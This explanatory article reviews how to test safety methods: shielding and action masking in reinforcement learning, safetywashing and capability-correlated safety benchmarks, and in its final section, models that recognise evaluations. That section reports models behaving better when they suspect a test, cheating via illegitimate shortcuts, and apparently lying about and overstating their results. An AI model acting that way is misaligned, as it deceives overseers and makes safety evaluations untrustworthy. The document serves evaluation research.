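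With a shield throughout, the agent scored 93.26, compared with 78.13 with no shield. Having the shield on in use added 17.84 points and training with it took away 2.71, for a net gain of 15.13. A developer who had tested only those two set-ups might have wrongly concluded that shielded training produces a better player. Training the agent normally and adding the shield at the end would have given a slightly higher score. It would also have meant accepting all the crashes during training, which do no harm in a video game but would matter a great deal in a warehouse.

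Many published comparisons include only these two set-ups. Pranger and Könighofer averaged results over five training runs per condition, but they compared only training with a shield and training without one. Their curves show that the shield prevents harm while it is on, but not what the agent would do if the shield were removed.

The shield adds 54.20 points to the score of the agent that trained with it and 17.84 to the score of the agent that trained without it, a difference of 36.36. The two agents score about the same with the shield on, so the difference comes from how much worse the shield-trained agent plays with it off. This suggests that the agent depends on the shield.

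Penalties for blocked moves reduced this dependence. With the shield off, the agent trained with the strict informed shield scored 17.85 points below the agent that had never had a shield. Strict training without penalties left a gap of 39.07 points, and the lenient informed shield left one of 33.08. The paper suggests that timing may explain the remaining gap. An informed shield penalizes a move that could lead to a crash some steps later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points for the move that causes the crash, which may be easier to learn from.

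With the shield on, none of the four agents lost a game through a collision, so shielded training made no measurable difference to safety in use. But zero collisions in 1,000 games is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, but the shields were on at the time, so the training curves include whatever the shield itself contributes. To separate that contribution from what the agents had learned, the researchers paused training every 10,000 steps and had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield did better in these games. The paper doesn't report the same regular tests with the shield on, so it leaves open whether shielded training would produce a good player sooner for someone who planned to keep the shield.

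### How much could be luck

With the shield on, the agent from ordinary training won 913 games and the agent from strict shielded training won 906. A reader can judge whether such a gap could be due to chance by estimating its standard error. A win rate p measured over n games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two win rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

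For 913 against 906, the standard error is about 13 games. The gap is only 7 games, so it is no evidence that either agent is better. The largest gap with the shield on, 925 against 906, is 19 games with a standard error of about 12, which could also easily be chance. With the shield off, the gap of 870 against 698 is 172 games with a standard error of about 18, more than nine times smaller, so luck in the games can't plausibly explain it.

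However, this calculation covers only luck during the test games. Training also involves luck, because the network's starting values and the exploration are random. The Snake paper mentions no repeated training runs. If each row of the table comes from one run, the 172-game gap shows that these two policies differ, but another pair of runs might give a different gap. All three agents from shielded training did worse without the shield, and a more cautious agent on a different map showed the same pattern, which is somewhat reassuring. The regular tests during training are weaker evidence, because successive snapshots of one run are not independent.

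Chance can make results vary widely between training runs. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) trained an agent without a mask ten times to stabilize a simulated quadrotor, and three of the ten runs never converged. A researcher who had trained it only once would have had about a 30% chance of concluding that the task was impossible without a mask.

### When the agent keeps learning after the shield is gone

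The study of shielding under partial observability seems to contradict the Snake results. Its agents learned six small grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or getting past patrolling robots, with only partial knowledge of where they were. Some lost their shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or gradually. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks.

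| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

In Snake, an agent trained with a shield did worse without it than an agent that had never had one. Here, the agents that suddenly lost their shield ended up with half as many violations as the agents that never had one, and the agents that gradually lost it had almost none.

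One possible reason is that the grid agents kept learning after the shield was removed. The Snake agents trained with a shield to the end and then played without it, whereas the grid agents had 4,000 more episodes to learn what the shield had been preventing before the violations in the last column were counted.

The numbers support this explanation. No violations could occur while the shield was on, so all 1,867 violations in the third row occurred in the 4,000 episodes after its removal, or in about 47% of those episodes. An agent that had learned the rules from the shield wouldn't have broken them that often. If the last column also covers 5,000 episodes, the rate had fallen to about 10% by the end. The agent therefore seems to have learned much of its caution after the shield was removed, by making the mistakes the shield used to prevent.

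But continued learning can't explain everything. The way the shield is removed clearly matters too, because the agents that lost it gradually also trained for 5,000 episodes and finished with 5 violations instead of 502.

The tasks also differ in how easily an agent finds rewards. Rewards in the grid tasks are so rare that the unshielded agents sometimes failed to learn the task, whereas the unshielded Snake agent won 870 of 1,000 games. According to the paper, the shield let the grid agents experience the rare reward early, and they kept this advantage after losing the shield. The unshielded Snake agent had no trouble finding rewards, so a shield could help it less.

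Two further tests would help settle the question. One is to copy the grid agents' policies when the shield is removed and test the copies without a shield or further learning. The other is to train the Snake agents further with the shield off and see whether they catch up. Continued learning is probably a large part of the explanation, but neither paper reports such a test, so this isn't established.

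A developer who says that a policy stays safe after its shield is removed should therefore report when they started counting violations. Counting only the 502 violations at the end suggests an improvement on 1,023 but omits the 1,867 others that the agent committed earlier.

### Controls that contain no information about danger

The on-off test shows when a safety mask makes a difference, but not why. The mask prevents wasted moves, shortens the list of choices and blocks harmful actions, all at once. Control experiments can separate these effects.

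The simplest control is a mask that blocks only infeasible actions, such as the wall mask in the warehouse. If the robot learns as fast with it as with the full mask, then blocking moves into people did not speed up learning. The difference in collisions between the two robots is then a good estimate of how many collisions blocking those moves prevented. The masks in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game also blocked only infeasible actions.

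A robot may also learn faster just because it has fewer actions to choose from, regardless of which ones are removed. To test this, a developer can count how many actions the safety mask blocks in each state and block the same number at random. The random mask has to keep the good actions, which the developer can identify from a robot that has already mastered the task in simulation. Otherwise, it might block the only way to a shelf, and the safety mask would look better for a reason unrelated to danger. The random mask should also block the same actions whenever the robot returns to the same state, so that the rules don't keep changing. If the robot learns as fast with this mask as with the safety mask, the speed comes from having fewer choices. Neither the Snake study nor the drone study included such a control.

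An experiment on language models comes close to separating the two benefits. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to choose chess moves. The name stands for verbalized action masking, because the mask is a list of allowed moves in the prompt. The model suggests a batch of moves, and a chess engine scores them. If the batch does not include the move the engine rates best, the model tries again with a prompt that omits the moves already suggested. This continues until the model finds the best move or reaches a fixed number of rounds. A move that is not on the list earns a penalty.

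The mask removes only legal, harmless moves from the list and keeps the best move there until the model finds it. It therefore contains no information about danger, but it still improved performance. On 10,000 chess puzzles held out from training, models trained with the shrinking list were more accurate than models trained without it on the same positions and with the same number of attempts. The smaller model with the shrinking list even beat the larger one without it. Avoiding illegal moves doesn't explain the gain, because the other models also saw a list of legal moves. In full games against an engine, the models trained with the shrinking list also made smaller errors.

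Stolz and colleagues show that a mask with no safety purpose can also appear to help greatly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. They designed masks for continuous actions, such as steering angles, that work with permitted sets of many shapes, not only boxes. Their ray mask shrinks the distance between a proposed action and the centre of the permitted set so that the result always falls inside the set. Suppose steering can range from −1 to 1 but only −0.2 to 0.6 is permitted, so the centre is 0.2. The mask turns a proposal of 1 into 0.6 and a proposal of 0.6 into 0.4. Different proposals always produce different actions, so the mask avoids the aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues found with projection.

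In three of the four tasks, the mask permits only safe actions. In the fourth, it keeps a simulated two-legged walker within a limit on the combined power of its joints, as if the walker ran on a battery. This mask prevents no harm. About 92% of possible actions exceed the limit. In tests after training, the walker with the ray mask earned an average return of 1,942, while an ordinary agent, whose episode ended whenever it exceeded the limit, earned about 1.

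The mask's large apparent benefit came mainly from preventing the violations that kept ending the agent's episodes, not from making walking much easier. The researchers also trained an ordinary agent with no power limit, and it earned 2,178. It learned only slightly more slowly than the masked agent, though almost none of its actions would have respected the limit. Results for both agents varied a lot, with standard deviations of roughly 1,000. When a masked agent far outperforms an unmasked one, a reader should check what happened to the unmasked agent each time it broke the constraint.

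In another of their comparisons, safety stays the same and only performance changes. An agent must steer around an obstacle to reach a goal. Some agents used a mask, and others replaced each forbidden action with a random permitted one. Both methods enforce the same constraint by executing only actions that avoid the obstacle, so any difference in return can't be a safety gain. The average return was 18.6 with the best mask and −60.2 with replacement, a difference of almost 79 points.

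Training with that mask took about 42 minutes, mostly because computing the permitted actions is slow, while training an ordinary agent took less than 3. The ordinary agent's average return was only −71.0, so it wasn't a real alternative here. But in an easier task, an agent with a mask could learn in fewer steps and still take longer to train.

A mask also gives the agent information about which actions someone considers dangerous. To test whether that information alone is enough, a developer can show the agent the mask without enforcing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* did this in the maze of traps. One agent received its ordinary observations, plus an estimate of where it might be and a list of the actions the shield would allow, but it could ignore the list. A shielded agent with only the ordinary observations did far better, so enforcement mattered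 more than information, at least in that maze.

Another useful test is to run an untrained policy behind the shield. In the same maze, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit in about 47 steps. Much of the shielded agent's early success there required no learning. In another task, where the agent must reach a door while a faster robot chases it, the shield raised a random policy's success rate only from about 1% to 8% and barely improved learning.

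### Comparing policies that perform equally well

An agent can avoid harm by doing nothing useful. In one of the grid tasks, an unshielded agent had to cross the grid without being caught by patrolling robots. It went to a corner the robots couldn't reach and stayed there. Its average reward was −100, when the best possible was 991. A count of violations at the end of training would have made this agent look perfectly safe.

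A risky agent can also look more capable than it is. In a refuelling task with very short episodes, the unshielded agent did better than the shielded one because it gambled on reaching the goal before its fuel ran out. The shielded agent went back to refuel and ran out of time. With longer episodes, this advantage disappeared.

A developer should compare harm at equal performance as well as after equal training. It can save copies of each policy throughout training, pick from each run the first copy that reaches a chosen level of performance, and count the harm each chosen copy does in the same tests. If the masked robot is safer than one that performs equally well without a mask, better performance can't be the reason.

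The drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues has enough data for this kind of comparison. The team trained policies five times with every combination of the filter, the correction penalty and the safe starting positions, then tested the resulting policies from 100 starting positions.

Each of these three changes to training had a different effect. The filter nearly eliminated violations during training, especially when combined with safe starting positions. Safe starting positions made learning much faster and raised the final return, although they don't restrict the drone's actions. Penalties for corrections also raised the return, reduced violations and made the flight smoother. All three changes together gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations. A developer who used only the safe starting positions could report much faster learning even though the drone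 kept breaking limits throughout training.

As another control, the team trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking limits. In tests with the filter on, a moderate penalty raised the average return from 200.2 to 210.3, compared with 214.1 for the best version of filtered training. The penalty alone therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement seen with the best filtered version.

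It is hard to tell whether the remaining 3.8-point difference is real. The study reports a spread of about 14 points around each average, but this combines variation between training runs with variation between starting positions. If nearly all the variation comes from the starting positions, the 500 test flights behind each average are close to independent, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, small enough to make the difference convincing. If nearly all of it comes from the training runs, each average rests on only five independent results, and the standard error is about 9 points, too large for the difference to be meaningful. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the flights within each training run and reporting how much those averages vary.

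The safety result is much clearer. In the same tests, the drone trained with a moderate penalty and no filter scored 210.3, and the one trained with the filter and a heavy correction penalty scored 210.7, so they flew equally well. During training, the first broke a limit on 67.0% of steps and the second on 0.22%. The filter reduced violations about 300-fold, and better flying can't explain the difference.

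Faster learning also reduces harm during training, because training can stop sooner. The fastest-learning unfiltered drone needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the fastest filtered one, and it broke a limit on 78.0% of its training steps. If violation rates were steady over training, the unfiltered drone would have committed roughly 640 times as many violations as the filtered drone before reaching that return. A factor of about 355 comes from the filter and a factor of 1.8 from faster learning. Both reduce harm, but another method could achieve the faster learning without any filter.

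The advantage was much smaller in the team's noisier simulation, where a penalty alone reduced violations from 47.7% of training steps to 14.3%. Filtered training reduced them to 11.9% with a light correction penalty and 6.3% with a medium one. The reported spreads are as large as 13 percentage points, so the difference between 14.3% and 11.9% could easily be chance. On the real drone, the penalty-trained policy earned 311.7 out of 375 and the best filtered policy earned 316.1. The policy trained with no penalty earned 263.5, so comparing the filtered policy only with that one would have greatly overstated the filter's benefit.

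### Whether the policy has learned the constraint

A policy that understands why some actions are forbidden might cope better when conditions change or the mask fails. *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, 2026) looks for this understanding in an agent that assigns each vehicle's computing job to a server. The setting is multi-access edge computing (MEC), in which small roadside servers process data for passing vehicles. An assignment is infeasible if the server lacks the processing power, memory or disk space, or if a job that has to move would stay on the same server.

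They trained one agent with a mask over infeasible assignments and another with a penalty for choosing them. Everything else was the same, and they trained each agent five times. The masked agent settled at a reward of around 280 after about 500,000 steps. The penalized agent needed about 900,000 steps and reached 240 to 250. At its worst, the penalized agent chose infeasible assignments about 65% of the time, but this fell to about 3% by the end of training.

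The researchers then used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. They sorted the inputs into those that determine whether an assignment is feasible, such as free memory, and those that determine how good it is, such as the distance to the server. The feasibility inputs accounted for 51.9% of the total influence in the masked agent and 59.7% in the penalized one, so the masked agent's decisions depended somewhat less on the information the constraint is based on.

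The agents differed more under conditions outside their training range. Within that range, the masked agent had been slightly better. Both agents had trained with two to five servers. When the researchers divided the same total capacity among seven or more, leaving less room on each, the masked agent's share of successfully placed jobs dropped sharply, while the penalized agent's declined more gradually. The same thing happened when the researchers added more vehicles than either agent had seen in training.

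The results fit the theory that a mask lets a policy ignore the reasons for a constraint, as one would expect given the zero gradient for masked actions. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference in attention is under eight percentage points and depends on how the researchers sorted the inputs. For example, they counted a server's current load as a matter of quality, although load is probably also related to how much room is left. They themselves suggest testing other groupings. Attention to an input also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since an agent can attend to free memory and still choose a full server.

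Sayegh and colleagues also don't say whether the masked agent kept its mask in the tests with more servers and vehicles. If it did, the mask was still ruling out infeasible assignments, and the agent must have been choosing badly among the feasible ones. Otherwise, the agent may have been missing a component it had always relied on. Testing the agent with the mask on and off would distinguish between these explanations. It would also measure more directly what the masked agent had learned, by showing how often it picks a server that can't take the job once the mask is gone. That figure is about 3% for the penalized agent, but the paper doesn't include one for the masked agent.

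## Checking that a safety score does not just measure capability

A developer can count collisions in a warehouse, but developers of language models usually have to rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a new model scores higher than the old one on a safety benchmark, it may be safer, or it may just be better at answering questions.

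### Where the word "safetywashing" comes from

Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company misleadingly presents itself as environmentally friendly. Scholl's example of greenwashing was television advertising, worth many millions of dollars, that featured a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron in California. His AI example was a company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl expected safetywashing to become more common as AI safety attracted more money and attention. He may not have been the first to use the word, since one commenter remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

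*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) made a similar comparison and listed tactics that companies might use. One was conflating safety with other desirable qualities of an AI system, which is close to what "safetywashing" means in Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper.

Scholl was writing about how people portray themselves and their projects, so a company that exaggerates its commitment to safety is safetywashing in his sense, whether or not its models have improved at anything. Ren and colleagues use the word for the technical mistake of counting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A researcher can make this mistake in good faith by training a larger model, seeing its truthfulness score rise and reporting progress on safety.

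They do think incentives encourage it. Work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers tends to be labeled safety work by default, companies want to look responsible when the public or regulators are watching, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to grantmakers.

Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to Scholl's post by recommending a questionnaire on which researchers would explain how their work reduces extreme risks. Another commenter predicted that researchers would do the work they had already planned and fill in the form just before the deadline. The 2024 paper instead offers a measurement, which is harder to satisfy with good writing alone.

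### How to turn twelve benchmarks into one capability score

The measurement requires a single number for how capable each model is. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects including mathematics, medical questions, common sense and logical reasoning. They put the scores in a table called the benchmark matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

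They then put the columns on a common scale by giving each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For example, if the average model gets 60% on a mathematics test and the standard deviation is 15 points, a model that gets 75% has a scaled score of 1.

The next step is to combine each row into one number by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models' totals out as much as possible. These weights are called the first principal component, or PC₁. Benchmarks that rise and fall together across models get large weights, and a benchmark unrelated to the others gets a small one. The capability score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the matrix.

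A single number summarized the 12 benchmarks fairly well, capturing 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores. On this measure, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Finally, they reversed the safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and compared each one with the capability scores. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which depends only on the order of the models. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 for safety. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80% in the paper's notation.

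They also correlated the safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26. This check doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks.

### What the chat models of 2024 showed

The table gives a selection of the results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
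|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that a judging model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
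| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues compare the 80% figure with the correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, which is 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore followed general capability about as closely as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined had a high correlation with general capability.

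The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. The biosecurity result is almost true by definition, because the benchmark consists of questions about hazardous knowledge, and a model that knows more biology gets more of them right. The sycophancy result is less obvious. The more capable models in this group were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

These correlations are rough because they come from only 26 models. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and about −84% to −37% for sycophancy, so the first correlation is clearly positive and the second clearly negative. But the interval for CrowS-Pairs runs from about −13% to 61%, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several models come from the same families and aren't independent.

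Similar-looking benchmarks can correlate very differently with capability. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short scenarios. In the ambiguous half, the scenario doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so a model that names someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. The other half is mostly a reading test, because the scenario contains the answer. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous half and 76.8% for the reading test. BBQ's creators included the reading test only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues found that Google had reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

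Tests of resistance to attack were just as mixed. AdvGLUE takes questions from an ordinary language test, GLUE, and adds typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the original GLUE questions, so the changes hardly affected what the test measured. But the jailbreak tests all correlated negatively with capability.

Ren and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to measure and report its capabilities correlation, because plausible arguments are not enough to predict it. One can reasonably argue that cleverer models won't fall for crude tricks, or that attackers will improve as fast as defenders. A researcher could not have worked out from either argument that AdvGLUE scores correlate with capability and jailbreak resistance does not.

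All these numbers come from older models. The strongest in the published list were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, which today's models far outperform, and the correlations can change even if the questions stay the same. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) noted that TruthfulQA had seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and they thought sycophancy might change in the same way. A developer who wants to rely on a benchmark in 2026 should recompute its correlation with capability, using current models.

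*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) includes the 2024 finding in a review of about 110 publications that criticize AI benchmarks. The review did not test any models, so it doesn't show whether the correlations still hold. It does show that the question has become more pressing, because the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. If a regulator asks for evidence of robustness and the benchmark mostly measures capability, a company could meet the requirement by training a bigger model.

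### How a calibration score can reward accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to check an answer.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If a model is always c confident and is right a fraction a of the time, its expected Brier score splits into two parts:

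(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is the calibration error. The second, called the refinement term, is small when the model is nearly always right.

A model that is always 70% confident and is 60% accurate has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. A more capable model that is always 100% confident and is 90% accurate scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The Brier score improves by more than half, even though both models' confidence exceeds their accuracy by ten percentage points. The second model is arguably more troubling because it never expresses uncertainty.

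Now suppose a safety researcher fixes the first model's calibration completely, so that it is 60% confident and 60% accurate. Its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24, an improvement of 0.01, compared with 0.15 from greater accuracy with no better calibration.

This happens with real models too. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across chat models. The root mean square calibration error, the square root of the calibration part alone, correlated at only 20.1%. The correlations were similar in image classifiers, at 98.5% and 15.2%. The calibration error also gave a result that a developer might not have wanted, since it was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in the base models, which had only been through pretraining.

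### What a correlation across models leaves open

A correlation across 26 models can't show what one method did to one model. TruthfulQA scores generally rise with capability, but a developer may still have raised a particular model's score by teaching it to stop repeating myths.

The correlation may not be due to capability. As shash42, a commenter on the forum post, pointed out, newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers began removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative biosecurity correlation could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. A researcher could also deliberately lower a correlation by choosing which models to include.

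In reply, adamk, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal or permanent link, and that they depend on the models and the capability benchmarks. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow. He also thought the method makes most sense when all the models were trained with the same mix of techniques, or even belong to the same family.

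This concession is important for dual-benefit methods. Suppose the makers of the fastest warehouse robots also mask moves that would run into people. Across all robots on the market, faster delivery will go with fewer injuries, so an injury test will have a high capabilities correlation even though the masks prevent real injuries. A high correlation is therefore a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't refute the safety claim.

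Correlation may also be the wrong statistic. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why one of the paper's diagrams referred to both the correlation and the slope, which is the number of points a benchmark score rises for each extra point of capability. With ordinary correlation, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the benchmark scores' standard deviation to the capability scores' standard deviation. (The paper's rank correlation doesn't follow this formula exactly.) Once the correlation is known, the slope therefore adds only information about how widely the scores vary. The commenter suggested reporting that variation directly or using the slope alone, since a benchmark is useful for safetywashing if greater capability raises its score a lot.

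A safety benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't show how much the score changes as models become more capable. Suppose two benchmarks both have a correlation of 80%, but existing models score between 40 and 90 on one and between 60 and 63 on the other. If a new method adds 10 points on the first, a larger model might have achieved the same. Ordinary gains in capability are unlikely to explain a 10-point gain on the second, because even the most capable models score at most 3 points above the others.

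adamk accepted most of this. He explained that the team had not thought closely about whether slopes were preferable, and had concentrated on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark. He agreed that a benchmark with little variation between models is usually harder to use for safetywashing, though not always. He added that scores can vary little for reasons that don't reflect well on a benchmark.

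The slope can also help estimate differential safety progress. Suppose that among comparable models, each extra point of capability goes with 4 extra points on a safety benchmark. A new training method raises one model's capability score by 1 and its safety score by 10. The capability gain would normally account for about 4 of those points, leaving about 6 for the method's own effect on safety. This estimate is rough because models with the same capability may differ by 6 points anyway, and the figure of 4 is too high if the more capable models also had more safety training.

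A deeper disagreement is over whether safety researchers should work on properties that improve with scale. adamk and colleagues argue that they should leave these to capabilities researchers. They borrow the phrase "bitter lesson" from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually outperform those that don't. They reason that if truthfulness improves whenever models get bigger, a safety team would do better to work on a problem that the next generation of models will still have.

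This is sensible advice about what to work on, but it doesn't settle whether a given method makes a system safer. A method that stops a model from giving false medical advice this year prevents harm even if next year's model wouldn't need it. Some alignment researchers also argue that abilities may carry over to unfamiliar situations more reliably than good behaviour does, so average scores could improve while rare and serious failures remain. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist in larger models, the current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. Both could easily be right, in which case a high score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a model is safe.

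They also don't regard a high correlation as bad in itself. They would ideally like a training technique that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that models automatically become safer as they become more capable. If someone found one, the benchmarks for those properties would all start to look like capability tests.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say explicitly. A benchmark that gave each model a random number would have a correlation near zero. A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, much like the agent that hid in a corner and broke no rules. A very weak model may resist some jailbreaks because it can't produce the harmful answer.

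Ren and colleagues' criticism may be least fair to scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They count GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as an oversight benchmark and find a 77.7% correlation with capability. But GPQA's questions were made difficult so that researchers could test whether people can get truthful answers from a more knowledgeable system. A model's own score on them was bound to measure capability. The relevant result of such an experiment is how much better the human supervisors do with a given oversight method. Ren and colleagues can fairly object to a paper that presents a higher GPQA score as progress on oversight.

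### Holding the model fixed

The obvious remedy is to compare a single model with and without the safety method, as in the on-off test. The model's size, its pretraining and its developer's other safety work are then the same on both sides, so they can't explain a difference in the safety score. This answers most of shash42's objection. It also makes the Brier score somewhat more useful, because a method that changes a model's confidence but not its answers can't improve the score through higher accuracy.

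Every dual-benefit method makes the model more capable, which can itself raise a safety score. If a developer trains a base model with human feedback, the model's truthfulness score may rise because it has become more honest or because it has become better at answering questions. The developer therefore also needs to compare the model with an equally capable one, such as the same base model trained in another way that yields the same capability gain.

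Ren and colleagues also doubt that researchers will keep to the rule. Their example is testing whether image classifiers can cope with blurred or noisy pictures. Early work used metrics that controlled for the classifier's general ability, but later work moved towards metrics that did not. Researchers commonly hold the model constant in some areas, such as detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. But once a metric becomes popular, researchers want better scores on it, and using a more capable model is often the easiest way to get them.

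They therefore recommend building the control into the benchmark. They treat root mean square calibration error as the example to follow, because it is in effect the Brier score without the part that rewards accuracy, so users don't have to remember to apply the control themselves. They also ask developers not to claim better safety without evidence of differential progress, and to recheck the correlations whenever new training techniques come into use.

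### Models that recognize a test

The Brier score rewards capability because of how it is calculated. A newer problem is that a capable model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which even a perfect formula would not prevent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. The institute's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. A developer who only searched the model's output for remarks about being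 tested would have wrongly concluded that it was recognizing evaluations less often.

The ability to recognize evaluations seems to spread quickly as models improve. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model can suspect a test without changing its behavior, so these rates alone don't show how far off a safety score is. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring the effect. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found good evidence of this in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect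 of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that even this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, which is what readers most need to know.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. A model that is aware of being tested would therefore get a better safety score than it should.

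A small experiment shows how this can distort a comparison between two models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum author peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In half of the conditions, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The table shows how often each model cheated.

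| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 57% | 34% |
| Told that it is in a benchmark | 53% | 7% |

The newer model's cheating rate was lower than the older model's by 23 percentage points without the extra line and by 46 points with it. A developer who ran only the openly labelled test would have reported twice the improvement. Even the 23 points may overstate the improvement, since Fable 5.2 could have guessed that the unlabelled version was also a test.

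The same author ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of such traps, and it cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the table covers only one task.

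Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compares agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. It covers long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

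They also found that performance depended on how the model interpreted the test's purpose. The model did substantially better when told the correct objective and substantially worse when told a wrong one. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often named the wrong objective in their reasoning.

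The wording of the prompt might explain part of the difference between the two results. The line added to Fable 5.2's prompt revealed both that this was a test and that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint that the shortcut was a trap. But the same hint barely affected Fable 5.1, so the models must also differ in how they use such information. Repeating the experiment with a line that mentions a benchmark but not its purpose would be an easy way to check whether the wording mattered.

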